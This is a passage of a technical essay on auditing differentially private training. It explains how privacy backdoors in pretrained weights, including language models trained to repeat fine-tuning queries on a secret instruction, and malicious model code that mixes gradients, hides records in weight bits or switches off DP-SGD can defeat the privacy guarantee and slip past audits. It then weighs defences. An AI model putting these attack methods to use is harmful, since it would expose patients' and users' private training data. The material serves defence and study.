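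At a claimed ε of 10 on MNIST, the filter reduced the audited value for a blank canary from 3.71 to 0, and test accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.9%. With 1,000 models instead of 400, the audited value fell from 4.01 to 0.09. The filter was less effective for a mislabelled digit, where the value fell from 2.45 to 0.69. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the value for the canary design of Jagielski and colleagues from 2.93 to 0. All these figures use both statistical shortcuts, which if anything makes the filter look worse. The filter reduced accuracy more on the shopping records, from 87.7% to 83.1% at ε = 10.

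Has the filter really made the training more private, or has it only made the audits blind? Modi and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

There is good reason to think the privacy is real, because a record that leaves training early stops affecting the weights, and the model has little chance to memorize it. The team also tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter still dropped it in every setting, on average no later than epoch 17 of 100. Earlier research had warned that removing the most vulnerable records can expose the next most vulnerable ones. To test for this, the team audited every ordinary MNIST record in the filtered models, and none was nearly as exposed as the canary had been without the filter.

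An audit plants conspicuous examples, called canaries, which are the kind the filter removes. A result near zero might therefore show only that the filter is good at finding canaries. When the team planted 500 mislabelled photographs at once, the audited ε for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

Attackers who could set gradients directly did far better. In one experiment, 500 canaries pushed the model in one direction and 600 slightly weaker ones pushed it back, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the stronger group and left the weaker one with nothing to offset it, which raised the audited ε for the group from 4.43 to 27.26. This doesn't contradict the claimed ε of 10, which applies to one record rather than 1,100. The team could not reproduce the attack with actual input records because it could not control their gradients well enough.

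Which explanation is right probably depends on the attacker. The extra protection may well be real against an outsider who can plant one image and sees only the final model. But the proof also covers attackers who set gradients and watch every update, and the experiments give no reason to think that the true ε is lower against them. Five hundred gradient canaries designed to stay just below the filter's cut-off gave 27.26 with or without it. A hospital using the filter should therefore still report ε = 10. Modi and colleagues note that new attacks can only raise the audited value.

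The filter also tends to remove minority examples. In a version of MNIST where colour marked 5% of each class as a minority, it dropped 21% to 28% of the minority images and less than 1% of the others. When the minority was only 0.5%, it dropped all of them. These images stand out to the model for the same reason that they are easier to detect. In a milder version of the dataset, without the filter, the audited ε was 1.15 for a minority canary and 0.04 for a majority canary. A hospital that used such a filter could end up with a model that has learned very little about rare diseases.

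## When the pretrained weights are malicious

Most of the audits above started from weights that nobody had tampered with. A hospital that downloads a pretrained model can't be sure of that, since anyone with an account can upload one to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. In 2024, three teams showed that a publisher can plant a privacy backdoor, a change to a model's weights that makes later fine-tuning reveal more of the fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr took the idea furthest, with an attack that recovers whole training records. They also worked out what such weights do to DP-SGD.

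### How an update can store a record

The attack relies on a simple fact about gradients. A typical unit in a neural network takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

where w is the unit's list of weights and b is one more adjustable number, the bias. If w · x + b is negative, the unit outputs zero and the record leaves w and b unchanged. Otherwise,

gradient for w = s · x and gradient for b = s

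where s is the rate at which the loss changes with h. The gradient for w is therefore a copy of the input multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for b is that number.

Suppose x is (0.2, 0.7), s is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The update changes w by (−0.1, −0.35) and b by −0.5. Anyone who has the weights from before and after the update can divide the change in w by the change in b and recover x exactly.

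In an ordinary network this reveals little, because each unit responds to many records and their contributions blend together. A malicious publisher can instead include units that respond to very few records. Earlier attacks on federated learning used such units too, but in that setting the dishonest server sees the updates as they happen. Because a publisher sees only the final model, thousands of later training steps could overwrite the stored record first. Feng and Tramèr solved this with a "data trap", a unit that stops responding once it has captured a record.

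### What the traps caught without differential privacy

Feng and Tramèr first tried this on a small network with 64 traps, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals. In May 2026, Anshumaan, Chauhan and Choudhary repeated the experiment in a University of Wisconsin course report, *Privacy Backdoors and the Tightness of DP-SGD*, and recovered 56 of 64 images. The other eight were blends of two or three photographs that had set off the same trap in the same batch.

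Traps are harder to build into transformers, the architecture behind most large models, but Feng and Tramèr still recovered training data from them. They extracted recognizable greyscale images from a vision transformer fine-tuned on Caltech 101, a photograph dataset. They also extracted nearly perfect copies of questions from BERT, an older language model, sometimes with a few stray words at the end. They recovered dozens of records from datasets of several thousand. A hospital attacked this way would leak only a small share of its records, though each would be almost complete.

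The traps also made the models less accurate. The vision transformer reached 82.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 95.0% for the original model, and BERT reached 78% on its task of sorting questions into 50 types. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate for the lost accuracy by tampering with a larger model. They report only the runs in which the model stayed usable, reasoning that a victim would notice a failed run and try again.

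Reading records out of the weights requires white-box access. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered complete images only from the small network. This took fewer than 10,000 queries, but they had to feed the network arbitrary lists of numbers, which a chatbot's customers can't do. Membership inference is much easier. A black-box attacker who prepares the weights for one chosen record can tell with certainty whether ordinary fine-tuning used that record.

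### What the same weights do under DP-SGD

DP-SGD disrupts the copying. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and clipping limits the whole update to length C, so a typical number in the stored copy is at most about C/55. Each step also adds noise with standard deviation σC to every number. At σ = 1, this noise is at least about 55 times as large as a typical number in the copy, which hides the picture.

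Noise hinders an attacker less if they already have the record and only want to know whether the hospital trained on it. The attacker prepares the weights so that one unit responds strongly to the target record and not at all to others. The target's gradient then falls almost entirely on a few weights that the attacker knows and that no other record affects. After clipping, this is the worst case that the DP-SGD proof allows for, and it recurs in every step whose lot includes the target.

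Along the direction the attacker watches, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of σC√T, as in the earlier hidden-state example. The target is in about qT of the lots and adds a push of length C each time, so the attacker plays roughly the bell-curve guessing game with

μ = q√T / σ

even though they see only the final model. They don't need its weights either, because the model's raw scores for the target, before and after fine-tuning, reveal the change.

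Feng and Tramèr applied this to a small convolutional network. They pretrained it on CIFAR-100, then froze everything except the final layer and fine-tuned that layer on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The first three columns below come from their results, and the others follow from the formula for μ and the inequalities given earlier:

| Proved ε | Epochs | ε implied by the attack | Attacker's accuracy at even odds | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Limit on that TPR from ε and δ |
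|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 53% | 0.2% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 | 60% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 69 | 3.6 | 66% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 8 | 156 | 5.8 | 73% | 3.3% | 99.97% |

The attack reaches 64% to 73% of the proved ε. Fine-tuning the last few layers instead of just one gave 72% at ε = 3. By comparison, when Nasr and colleagues audited an ordinary photograph in a model with ordinary weights, they certified a lower bound on ε of only 0.31, against a proved ε of 4.

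The attack does not reach the full ε because it uses only the sum of the updates. At q = 0.01 the target is absent from 99% of the steps, but the sum still includes their noise. An attacker who saw each update separately could give more weight to the steps with an unusually large push. The leading term of the moments accountant gives that attacker a μ of about 1.64 in the 156-epoch run, compared with 1.25 for an attacker who sees only the final model. The difference shrinks as σ grows. In the hospital's earlier example run, with σ = 4, it is less than 2%, so keeping the intermediate models secret would give almost no protection against a backdoor of this kind.

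Anshumaan and colleagues repeated the DP-SGD calculation and got 0.69, 1.41, 2.97 and 5.78 for proved ε values of 1.08, 2.01, 4.12 and 8.01, again 64% to 72% of the proved values. They also present a theorem that an ideal backdoor reaches the proved ε exactly. This is inconsistent with their results, which come from a formula for an ideal backdoor but reach at most 72% of the proved ε. They attribute the shortfall to using a single target, but the lost detail about individual steps explains it better.

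### The argument against large values of ε

Developers often accept a large ε because they expect real leakage to be far below the bound. Feng and Tramèr cite a production system for federated learning with an ε above 8. They argue that accepting a large ε is insecure when the developer doesn't trust the model's publisher. Developers have observed leakage far below the bound with benign weights, but nothing guarantees this for malicious ones. The bound itself still holds, but at ε = 8 it allows almost any amount of leakage.

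The evidence that the gap closes rests partly on calculation, because Feng and Tramèr calculated their values of ε and did not measure them in repeated training runs. They checked that at least 97% of the target's gradient falls on the intended weights, and correcting for the rest lowers the results only moderately. The calculation also assumes that the network keeps misclassifying the target in the same way throughout training. An attacker who sets the final layer can ensure this, but if the hospital initializes that layer itself, Feng and Tramèr rely on a rough estimate that the assumption will usually hold. Their networks also reached only 36% to 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, in the audits described in the previous section, Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained real models from weights chosen to maximize leakage, and measured an ε of about 7 at a claimed 10. Together, the two results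 make it hard to defend a large ε by pointing to audits with ordinary weights.

It is realistic to assume frozen layers, since private fine-tuning often trains only the last layers. Freezing also helps the attacker, because training can't change the part of the network that recognizes the target.

The attacker must also already have the target record and choose it before publishing the model. That rules out a stranger hoping to find something interesting, but not someone who has a stolen copy of a patient's X-ray and wants to know which clinic treated the patient.

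The argument is weakest in its last step, which infers from a large ε that there is no protection. In the 156-epoch run, when the target is equally likely to be in the training data or not, the attacker guesses correctly 73% of the time. Without DP-SGD, the same kind of attack is never wrong. The implied ε of 5.8 comes from the far end of the trade-off curve, where the attacker answers "member" so rarely that they detect the target in about 4 of 100,000 runs and raise a false alarm in about 1 of 10 million. Even an attacker who sees every update would be right at most about 79% of the time. This limit follows from the privacy proof, so it holds even if the pretrained weights are malicious.

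So "insecure" seems too strong for this run, although Feng and Tramèr are right that nobody should rely on a safety margin that hasn't been proven. As with the noisy count earlier, a hospital that calculates the whole trade-off curve may find the worst case more acceptable than ε alone suggests.

### LoRA, larger models and unknown targets

Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. LoRA is a popular method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. The other attacks cover LoRA and larger models, but mostly without differential privacy.

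Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack aimed only at membership inference. The attacker changes how well the pretrained model predicts the target records, which widens the difference in loss between targets later used in fine-tuning and those that aren't. To infer membership afterwards, the attacker needs only the model's output scores. When the researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a medical language model, on hospital notes with invented records of patients with rare diseases, tampering raised the detection rate for these records from 2.4% to 93.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

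The team varied the fine-tuning method in a test with GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, and a set of personal details such as names and addresses. These are the detection rates at the same false-positive rate:

| Fine-tuning method | Ordinary weights | Malicious weights |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| LoRA on a model compressed to 8 bits | 1.8% | 6.5% |
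| LoRA on a model compressed to 4 bits | 1.6% | 4.9% |

LoRA clearly reduced leakage, but LoRA fine-tuning with malicious weights still leaked far more than full fine-tuning with ordinary weights. Compressing the model's weights reduced leakage much further but lowered quality somewhat. These rates probably overstate the risk to a record that appears only once, because each set of details appeared ten times in the training data. Larger models, up to 2.7 billion weights, generally leaked more.

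Wen and colleagues also found that the attacker does not need to know every record in advance. Tampering aimed at 500 sets of personal details also raised the detection rate for similar, untargeted details to about 66%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the need for a known target as partially relaxed. The attacker still needs a candidate record at the time of the test.

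*PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) targets both membership inference and extraction. The attacker tampers with the weights and also recommends legitimate-looking settings for the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues write that this can break the apparent invulnerability of parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, and of differentially private fine-tuning. For DP, that can only mean more leakage within the bound. They also warn against releasing even perfectly sanitized copies of a dataset. The ε of the fine-tuning doesn't cover such copies. Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, also increased both kinds of leakage, using machine unlearning, which normally makes a model forget data.

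*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no target. The publisher trains the model to answer a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. When a company later fine-tunes the model on its own queries and answers, the instruction makes the model repeat the company's queries instead. The attacker only has to chat with the finished model. In models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word, or 94.9% when the attacker knew how the queries began. For one 7-billion-weight model, it recovered 39.6% of the queries, compared with 9.1% when a model without the backdoor was given the same instruction. The attack also worked when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA.

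However, Zhang and colleagues' attack requires fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which several popular tools do by default. Training only on the answers should therefore block most of the attack. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* adds that attacks built around an opening word tend to miss rare, random strings such as passwords for online services.

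The newest attack, described in *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), again stores records in separate units. During federated fine-tuning, a dishonest server sends participants a malicious adapter, a small add-on that they train while the main model stays frozen. In nearly every setting, the attack rebuilt 59% to 79% of one participant's 800 texts. A cryptographic protocol that showed the server only the participants' combined update did not stop it, because the server gave everyone else adapters that barely changed during training. With AdamW, the usual training method for language models, which mixes gradients from many steps, the attack still recovered texts with the right meaning but many wrong words. The rest of the model can use LoRA, but the malicious adapter can't, because LoRA's small matrices lose too much of the stored text. The server also chooses the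 adapter's activation functions, so it controls slightly more than the weights.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker sees | Must the attacker have the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, data traps | Recover records | Final weights | No |
| Feng and Tramèr, DP-SGD | Detect a record | Model's raw scores | Yes, before publishing |
| Wen and colleagues | Detect records | Model's scores | Yes, or similar ones before publishing |
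| Zhang and colleagues | Recover queries | Written replies | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Recover texts | Combined update in federated learning | No |

Only the second row has an ε close to the proved one, and that row comes from a small image network. It is an open question whether malicious weights can bring ε that close to the proved bound in a large language model trained with LoRA.

### What a defender can do

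One defence is to inspect the weights before using them. Shi and colleagues note that a defender could look for the repeated rows of weights and unusual biases in their adapter, although an attacker could disguise these, which would make the attack somewhat less effective. A check for these signs may also miss other attacks. *TriShield* (2026), a defence designed against Shi and colleagues' attack, starts with such a check and adds two layers of protection during training. The aim is to keep the loss of accuracy below 0.3 percentage points.

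A developer could also look for a backdoor by prompting the model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether someone who didn't know their backdoor's secret instruction could expose it with a similarly worded one. This worked, as the backdoored model repeated 26.7% of the queries and a clean model only 4.6%. But when the secret instruction was a string of nonsense, the backdoored model repeated just 6.2% in the same test, close to the clean model's rate. Fine-tuning for longer made the leak worse, because the model memorized more of the new data.

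Zhang and colleagues also tested DP-SGD by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 mathematics problems. Without DP, an average of 50.9% of each reply to the secret instruction matched a training query. With DP, the match fell to between 0.9% and 1.3% for every ε from 4 to 100, but accuracy on new problems also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. They conclude that DP works but reduces accuracy too much to be practical. We can infer little from this result about which ε is safe. The guarantee at ε = 100 is practically meaningless, so the protection in that run came from clipping and noise disrupting the attack, or from the model having learned very little. An attack designed for DP-SGD, like Feng and Tramèr's, could do much better at the same ε.

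An easier defence is to get the pretrained weights from a trusted source. Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums, which are short codes computed from a model's files that change if anyone alters the files. A hospital can then detect a tampered copy of a well-known model, but not a backdoor that the original publisher put in. If the publisher is honest and the files are intact, the low leakage measured in ordinary audits becomes relevant again, though the proved ε doesn't improve.

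With a small ε, the hospital depends much less on the publisher's honesty. In the three-epoch run, at a proved ε of 1, the malicious weights let the attacker guess correctly only 53% of the time. But this protection applies to a single image. If a patient has ten images in the data and the weights isolate all of them, their effects add up, μ rises from 0.17 to about 1.7, and the attacker guesses correctly about 80% of the time.

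## When the training or model code is malicious

DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, so a small ε limits what even malicious weights can reveal. But the guarantee depends on the code implementing DP-SGD correctly. Someone who controls the code that computes the gradients, or the code that clips them and adds noise, can make the hospital's ε meaningless while training seems to run normally.

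### Storing records in an accurate model

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) gave an early demonstration. In its scenario, a client trains a model on a secure computer with somebody else's code. The code has no internet access, and its author never sees the training. The client checks that the model is accurate, then publishes it or lets customers query it. The training records can therefore leak only through the model.

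One method hides training data in the least significant bits of a model's weights. The models tested stored each weight as a 32-bit number, and roughly the last 20 bits hardly affected accuracy. After ordinary training, the malicious code compressed some of the training data and wrote it over those bits. A model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic had 2.6 million weights and could hold 57 million bits, enough for 70% of its training documents. Its accuracy with the hidden data was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for the ordinary model. Today's models have far more room, and one with 7 billion weights could hold 875 megabytes at just one bit per weight.

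An attacker needs the model's weights to read those bits. Song and colleagues designed an attack for someone who can only query the model. The malicious code added artificial images to the training set, with labels that encoded the pixels of real photographs. The model learned these labels along with its real task, so the attacker could regenerate the artificial images, submit them and read the labels back. This recovered 17 faces from a model that answered only "male" or "female". Each face had 2,500 pixels at 4 bits per pixel, so the attack needed 170,000 artificial images, three times the number of real ones. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

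Song and colleagues note that research on private training, including DP-SGD, assumes a public algorithm that everyone has agreed on. They did not test their attacks against DP-SGD, but the premises of its privacy proof show where it would fail. Overwriting bits after the last noisy step uses the records again, so it isn't post-processing, and the model has no finite ε. DP-SGD would clip and add noise to the gradients of the artificial images, but a single photograph determines the labels of 10,000 of them. DP-SGD would protect each artificial image separately, while the photograph would get only the guarantee for a group of 10,000, which is too weak to be useful.

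A client can destroy data stored in the low bits of the weights by overwriting those bits with random values, without reducing accuracy. This doesn't help against the artificial images, which leave no visible trace in the weights.

### Code that comes with the weights

A hospital can avoid a stranger's training code by using a well-known library, but model code is harder to avoid. Older networks consisted of standard layers, so a short configuration file was enough to rebuild them. A new design may need its own program, which the publisher distributes with the weights. Common libraries download and run this program if the user turns on an option to trust remote code.

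In DP-SGD, the hospital has to trust the model code. This code receives the training examples and computes the outputs from which the gradients come, and it normally runs in the same process as the clipping and the noise. Even if the hospital wrote its entire DP-SGD program itself, a stranger's model code may still process the records before the gradients are computed.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted how many published models come with such code. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) did. Across five platforms, the total was about 45,000. Publishers added fewer than a hundred such repositories a month to Hugging Face in late 2022, but 4,898 in April 2025. None of the five platforms fully isolates the code from the rest of the user's computer.

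These figures count repositories and don't show how often the code runs. The share among models that people actually use may be much higher than 1.74%. Li and colleagues report in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run the publisher's code.

Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 online discussions of the trust option. Many users thought that it only let the library load metadata, meaning descriptive information about the model. In fact it lets the publisher's program do anything that the user's own programs can do. (People who post about an option are often the ones having trouble with it, so the mistake may be less common among users in general.)

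The team ran several security scanners on the code and found plenty of careless programming but no clear evidence of embedded malware. This is only slightly reassuring, because code can break DP-SGD's guarantee through ordinary arithmetic on the wrong examples, without opening a connection, stealing a password or doing anything else that such scanners look for.

### One record in many gradients

The proof for a single DP-SGD step requires each gradient to come from one example, so that adding or removing a record changes the clipped sum by at most the clipping norm C. Model code breaks this requirement if it processes the whole lot together and lets one record affect the gradients of m other examples.

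Removing that record takes away its own gradient, which has a length of at most C. It also changes the m other gradients. Clipping limits each of these to length C with the record and without it, but the two versions can point in opposite directions, so each gradient can move by up to 2C. The sum can therefore shift by up to

C + m · 2C = (1 + 2m)C

For example, malicious code could check whether a certain patient's X-ray is in the lot and, if so, reverse the gradients of ten other patients.

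The noise still has standard deviation σC, because the program that adds it has no way of knowing that the sensitivity has changed. Suppose an attacker knows that the record is in this lot if it is in the data at all, so that sampling gives no protection. The attacker then faces the bell-curve guessing game with μ = (1 + 2m)/σ. At σ = 4, this gives:

| Other gradients affected (m) | Largest shift of the sum | μ | Best accuracy at even odds | σ needed to restore μ = 0.25 |
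|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 0.25 | 55% | 4 |
| 1 | 3C | 0.75 | 65% | 12 |
| 3 | 7C | 1.75 | 81% | 28 |
| 10 | 21C | 5.25 | 99.6% | 84 |

In a lot of 600, malicious code can turn an almost useless attack into an almost perfect one by misusing only ten other examples. The clipping function still works correctly, the noise has the stated size, and the privacy accountant outputs the same ε as before.

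### Records that stay in memory

Giving the model code only one example at a time does not work as a precaution if the code can store earlier examples, because it can then use them to change the gradients of later ones.

Memory also defeats the sampling argument, which relies on a record influencing only the steps whose lot includes it, or 1% of steps at q = 0.01. Code with a memory can store a record the first time it appears in a lot, which takes 100 steps on average. The record can then affect every later step, whether or not it is in the lot.

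The effect on a whole run is drastic. Take the earlier example with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, for which the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26. With honest code, an attacker who adds up the updates faces a μ of about 0.25 and guesses correctly 55% of the time. Now suppose that malicious code stores the target record when it first appears and, in each of the remaining 9,900 steps or so, uses it to reverse one other example's gradient. Each reversal shifts the sum by 2C, so each step has a μ of 0.5, and together they give

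μ = 0.5 × √9,900 ≈ 50

The attacker is then practically never wrong, although the accountant still reports 1.26.

This is consistent with the result of Modi and colleagues that a training program may drop or replace records between steps, because their program bases these changes on the models produced so far. The accounting already covers those models, which come from noisy sums, but a raw record in the code's memory has had no noise added to it.

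### An attack through model code alone

Li and colleagues tested what malicious model code can do during the fine-tuning of a language model. In their scenario, the victim uses its own training scripts and data on a computer with no outside connection. The attacker supplies only the model code and can later chat with the finished model, but never sees its weights. The code searches the fine-tuning data for secrets such as passwords, card numbers and phone numbers, and makes the model memorize them.

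The team planted invented secrets in collections of emails, medical questions and programming tasks. Each collection contained between about 170 and 850 secrets, which made up 0.37% of the text. Without differential privacy, the attacker recovered more than 98% of them exactly. The models' scores on their intended tasks fell by 1% to 3%. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which relies on malicious weights, recovered none of these secrets.

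The attack's capacity was limited, though this matters little to an attacker who wants only a few passwords. When secrets made up 0.82% of the text, the attack recovered 17% of them from a model with 3 billion weights and 47% from one with 8 billion.

With DP-SGD at a stated ε of 4, the attacker recovered nothing. But when the model had to learn a new skill from the data, DP-SGD removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

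The zero is good news about this attack, but it shouldn't count as a guarantee. Li and colleagues report no version of the attack adapted to DP-SGD, such as one that tries to reveal only whether a single patient is in the data. The accountant also calculates the stated ε of 4 only from σ, q and the number of steps, so it is a valid guarantee only if the model code isn't malicious.

They also write that malicious code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off during training. They report no test of this, but it is plausible because any part of an ordinary Python program can modify the other parts, and the model code runs alongside the functions that clip gradients and add noise. A hospital would then have a model trained without differential privacy and a log that records ε = 4. So far, the evidence shows only that DP-SGD stopped the attack when it ran properly, and nothing in the usual set-up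 ensures that it does.

### Why testing the model is not enough

If the hospital audited the training program instead, it might well catch code that always mixes examples, but code that reacts to only one patient's X-ray would process the canaries normally and pass the audit.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves a general version of this point using a training algorithm with a hidden backdoor. The algorithm normally trains with differential privacy, but it outputs the training dataset when someone activates the backdoor. An auditor who can only run the algorithm and inspect its results therefore can't verify that it satisfies differential privacy at any ε.

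This is a more serious limitation than the usual one, that an audit gives only a lower bound on privacy loss. Somebody has to inspect the code or restrict what it can do, because more computing power or a better canary would not help.

### Where the trust goes

The remedies differ in whom they protect and whom people have to trust instead. The first two protect an honest hospital that doesn't trust a model's publisher. The others protect patients and regulators who don't trust the organization that trains the model.

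| Remedy | Removes the need to trust | Requires trust in |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed model code | The model's publisher | The reviewers and the library's maintainers |
| Isolated model code | The model's publisher | The isolation, and the program that clips and adds noise |
| Trusted hardware with attestation | The organization that trains the model | The chip maker, and the reviewers of the certified program |
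| Cryptographic proof of training | The organization and the chip maker | The proof system, and the reviewers of what it proves |

### Reviewed model code

The easiest remedy is to refuse the publisher's code and load only the weights into an implementation that experts have already reviewed. This leaves the hospital with only the risk from malicious weights. The standard libraries include reviewed implementations of widely used architectures, and Siddiq and colleagues found many developers asking for more of them so that they would no longer need the trust option.

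If no reviewed version exists, somebody has to read the code. Reviewing every model on a large platform is impractical. OpenMMLab, one of the platforms that Siddiq and colleagues studied, has its maintainers check every contribution, but it had only 16 repositories. Automatic review also did poorly against Li and colleagues' attack. Four scanners raised no alerts. Two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 30 reviews, and none identified the code as stealing training data, although both models described parts of it as non-standard.

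Those reviews used a general prompt about code safety. A reviewer who knows the DP-SGD proof can ask much narrower questions that don't require guessing the author's intentions: whether any operation combines different examples, whether anything from one example survives until the next, and whether the code writes to any part of the saved model. Li and colleagues concede that someone who carefully traces the data flow might find their attack. A review applies only to the version the reviewer read. The hospital should keep using that exact version, because someone who hijacks the publisher's account could replace the file later.

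### Isolated model code

A hospital can also run the publisher's code without trusting it, by letting it compute gradients in isolation and leaving the clipping and noise to a trusted program. The hospital must give the code one example at a time, which keeps m at zero, and erase its memory after each example, which stops a record from affecting later steps.

The privacy guarantee also requires that only the trusted program can write the saved model. Otherwise, the untrusted code could store training records in it, as Song and colleagues did. The untrusted code must also be unable to read or set the random seed, or its author could later reproduce the noise and subtract it.

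Under these conditions, malicious code can do no more than malicious weights can. Cutting the internet connection alone achieves none of this. Song and colleagues assumed that the client had already cut it, and their code still stored the records in the model.

Isolation would probably make training slow. Graphics processors are fast because they handle many examples together, and starting every example from a clean state loses much of that speed. After training, the hospital can run the publisher's code normally to answer queries. This is post-processing, as long as the code retains nothing from training and has no access to the records.

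### Trusted hardware

Patients and regulators can't see what program the hospital or company runs. A trusted execution environment helps through attestation, in which the processor computes a short fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with a key that outsiders can check. A regulator compares this fingerprint with that of a program experts have reviewed. If they match, the company ran the reviewed program.

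Hardware is still an obstacle. Ge and colleagues report that among Nvidia's processors for AI, only the most recent generation, such as the B200, fully supports training inside a trusted environment. The H100 and H200 support it but run substantially slower, and older models like the A100 don't support it. Trusted environments on ordinary processors are widely available, but training an image model on CIFAR-10 entirely inside one took about 20 times as long as usual, an even greater slowdown than for language models.

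Their own system therefore relies on the random checks described earlier. Different processors round numbers differently, so the recomputed gradients never match the originals exactly and the system must tolerate small deviations. A dishonest company could hide small manipulations within that tolerance. To prevent these from accumulating, the system adds up the deviations it finds and aborts training when the total exceeds a set limit.

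If the system checks 10% of the steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching a company that forges 50 steps. But it has only a 10% chance of catching a company that forges a single step, which is enough to expose one patient.

Ge and colleagues have a theorem about this. Suppose M of the T steps submit an arbitrary gradient that may depend on all the data, while the trusted environment still limits its length and adds the correct noise. For a dataset of N records, ε then grows by a factor of approximately

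√( 1 + (M/T) · (4N² − 1) )

This is essentially the earlier calculation with every other example in the lot under the attacker's control. With 60,000 records and lots of 600, one forged step in 10,000 raises μ from about 0.25 to 300, and the formula gives a factor of 1,200. Ge and colleagues argue that a company interested only in accuracy has no reason to do this, which seems right, but random checks offer little protection against someone who would do it to learn about one patient.

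Even checking every step won't help if the malicious code is part of the program that the trusted environment certifies, because the environment would run the same code and get the same manipulated gradients, so the check would pass. Attestation proves that a certain program ran, but only a review or a proof can show whether that program is private.

*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that confidential computing requires either trusted hardware modules, which enlarge the part of the system that must work correctly, or a trusted third party.

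### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker. For a zero-knowledge proof, the company first publishes a commitment to its dataset, which fixes the contents without revealing them. It then proves that it trained on that data in the declared way.

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a protocol for DP-SGD, covering the random sampling as well as the noise. Shamsabadi and colleagues wanted an alternative to audits, partly because audits work best when the company shares its intermediate models and some of its data. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 to 91% accuracy with a certified guarantee of ε = 0.55 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This took about 100 hours, a long time for a dataset of 60,000 small images. That running time and the overheads that Ge and colleagues report even for small models suggest that certifying the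 training of a large language model in this way is still far off.

Proofs of training may come to need less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning with a small adapter the natural place to start, because most of the model stays fixed, and describes methods that combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. It also mentions a less demanding kind of proof, which takes the same amount of computation however many training steps there are. This proof shows that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, but it doesn't establish anything about privacy. A regulator therefore needs to know which statement a certificate proves.

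A proof can catch malicious model code only if the statement it proves includes the computation of the gradients. A proof that covers only clipping and noise would still pass if the gradients already mixed several patients' records. *VeriDP* describes proofs that cover the gradients, clipping, averaging and noise at every step. Mixed gradients fail such a check if the statement defines each gradient as a function of one example. But if the statement is only that the company ran the publisher's program correctly, malicious code passes, as it does with attestation.

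A correct proof about a correct program can still mislead people, because the company chooses the data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine published systems that certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. They judged six at least partly vulnerable to companies that manipulate their training data. Confidential-DPproof was the only one for differential privacy. A company can attack it by copying a patient's record several times before committing to the dataset. The company then trains honestly and gets a valid certificate.

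Suppose the company includes ten copies of one patient's record and obtains the certificate for ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. By the group formula given earlier, the patient's guarantee weakens to ε = 5.5 and δ = 0.003. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the detection rate rises from 0.17% to about 25%.

Luck and colleagues say that this breaks the scheme's privacy analysis. More precisely, the certificate still holds for each copy as a separate record, but patients care about a guarantee for a person, and the proof doesn't establish that each person has only one record. The auditor can't look for copies because the proof hides the dataset. The company could be required to prove that no two committed records are identical, but it could evade this check by changing a single pixel in each copy.

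## Honest code that does not match the proof

Most people who write private training programs want the guarantee to hold, but they can lose it by accident. Sampling or averaging slightly differently from the procedure in the proof is enough to break it, and the stated ε does not reveal the mistake, just as it does not reveal malicious code.

### Shuffled data with an ε for Poisson sampling

Ordinary training software shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch and cuts it into equal-sized lots. Poisson sampling is slower because it needs random access to the whole dataset and produces lots that vary in size, which graphics processors handle badly. Many developers therefore shuffle the data but report the ε for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still focuses on shuffling because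 practical implementations use it.

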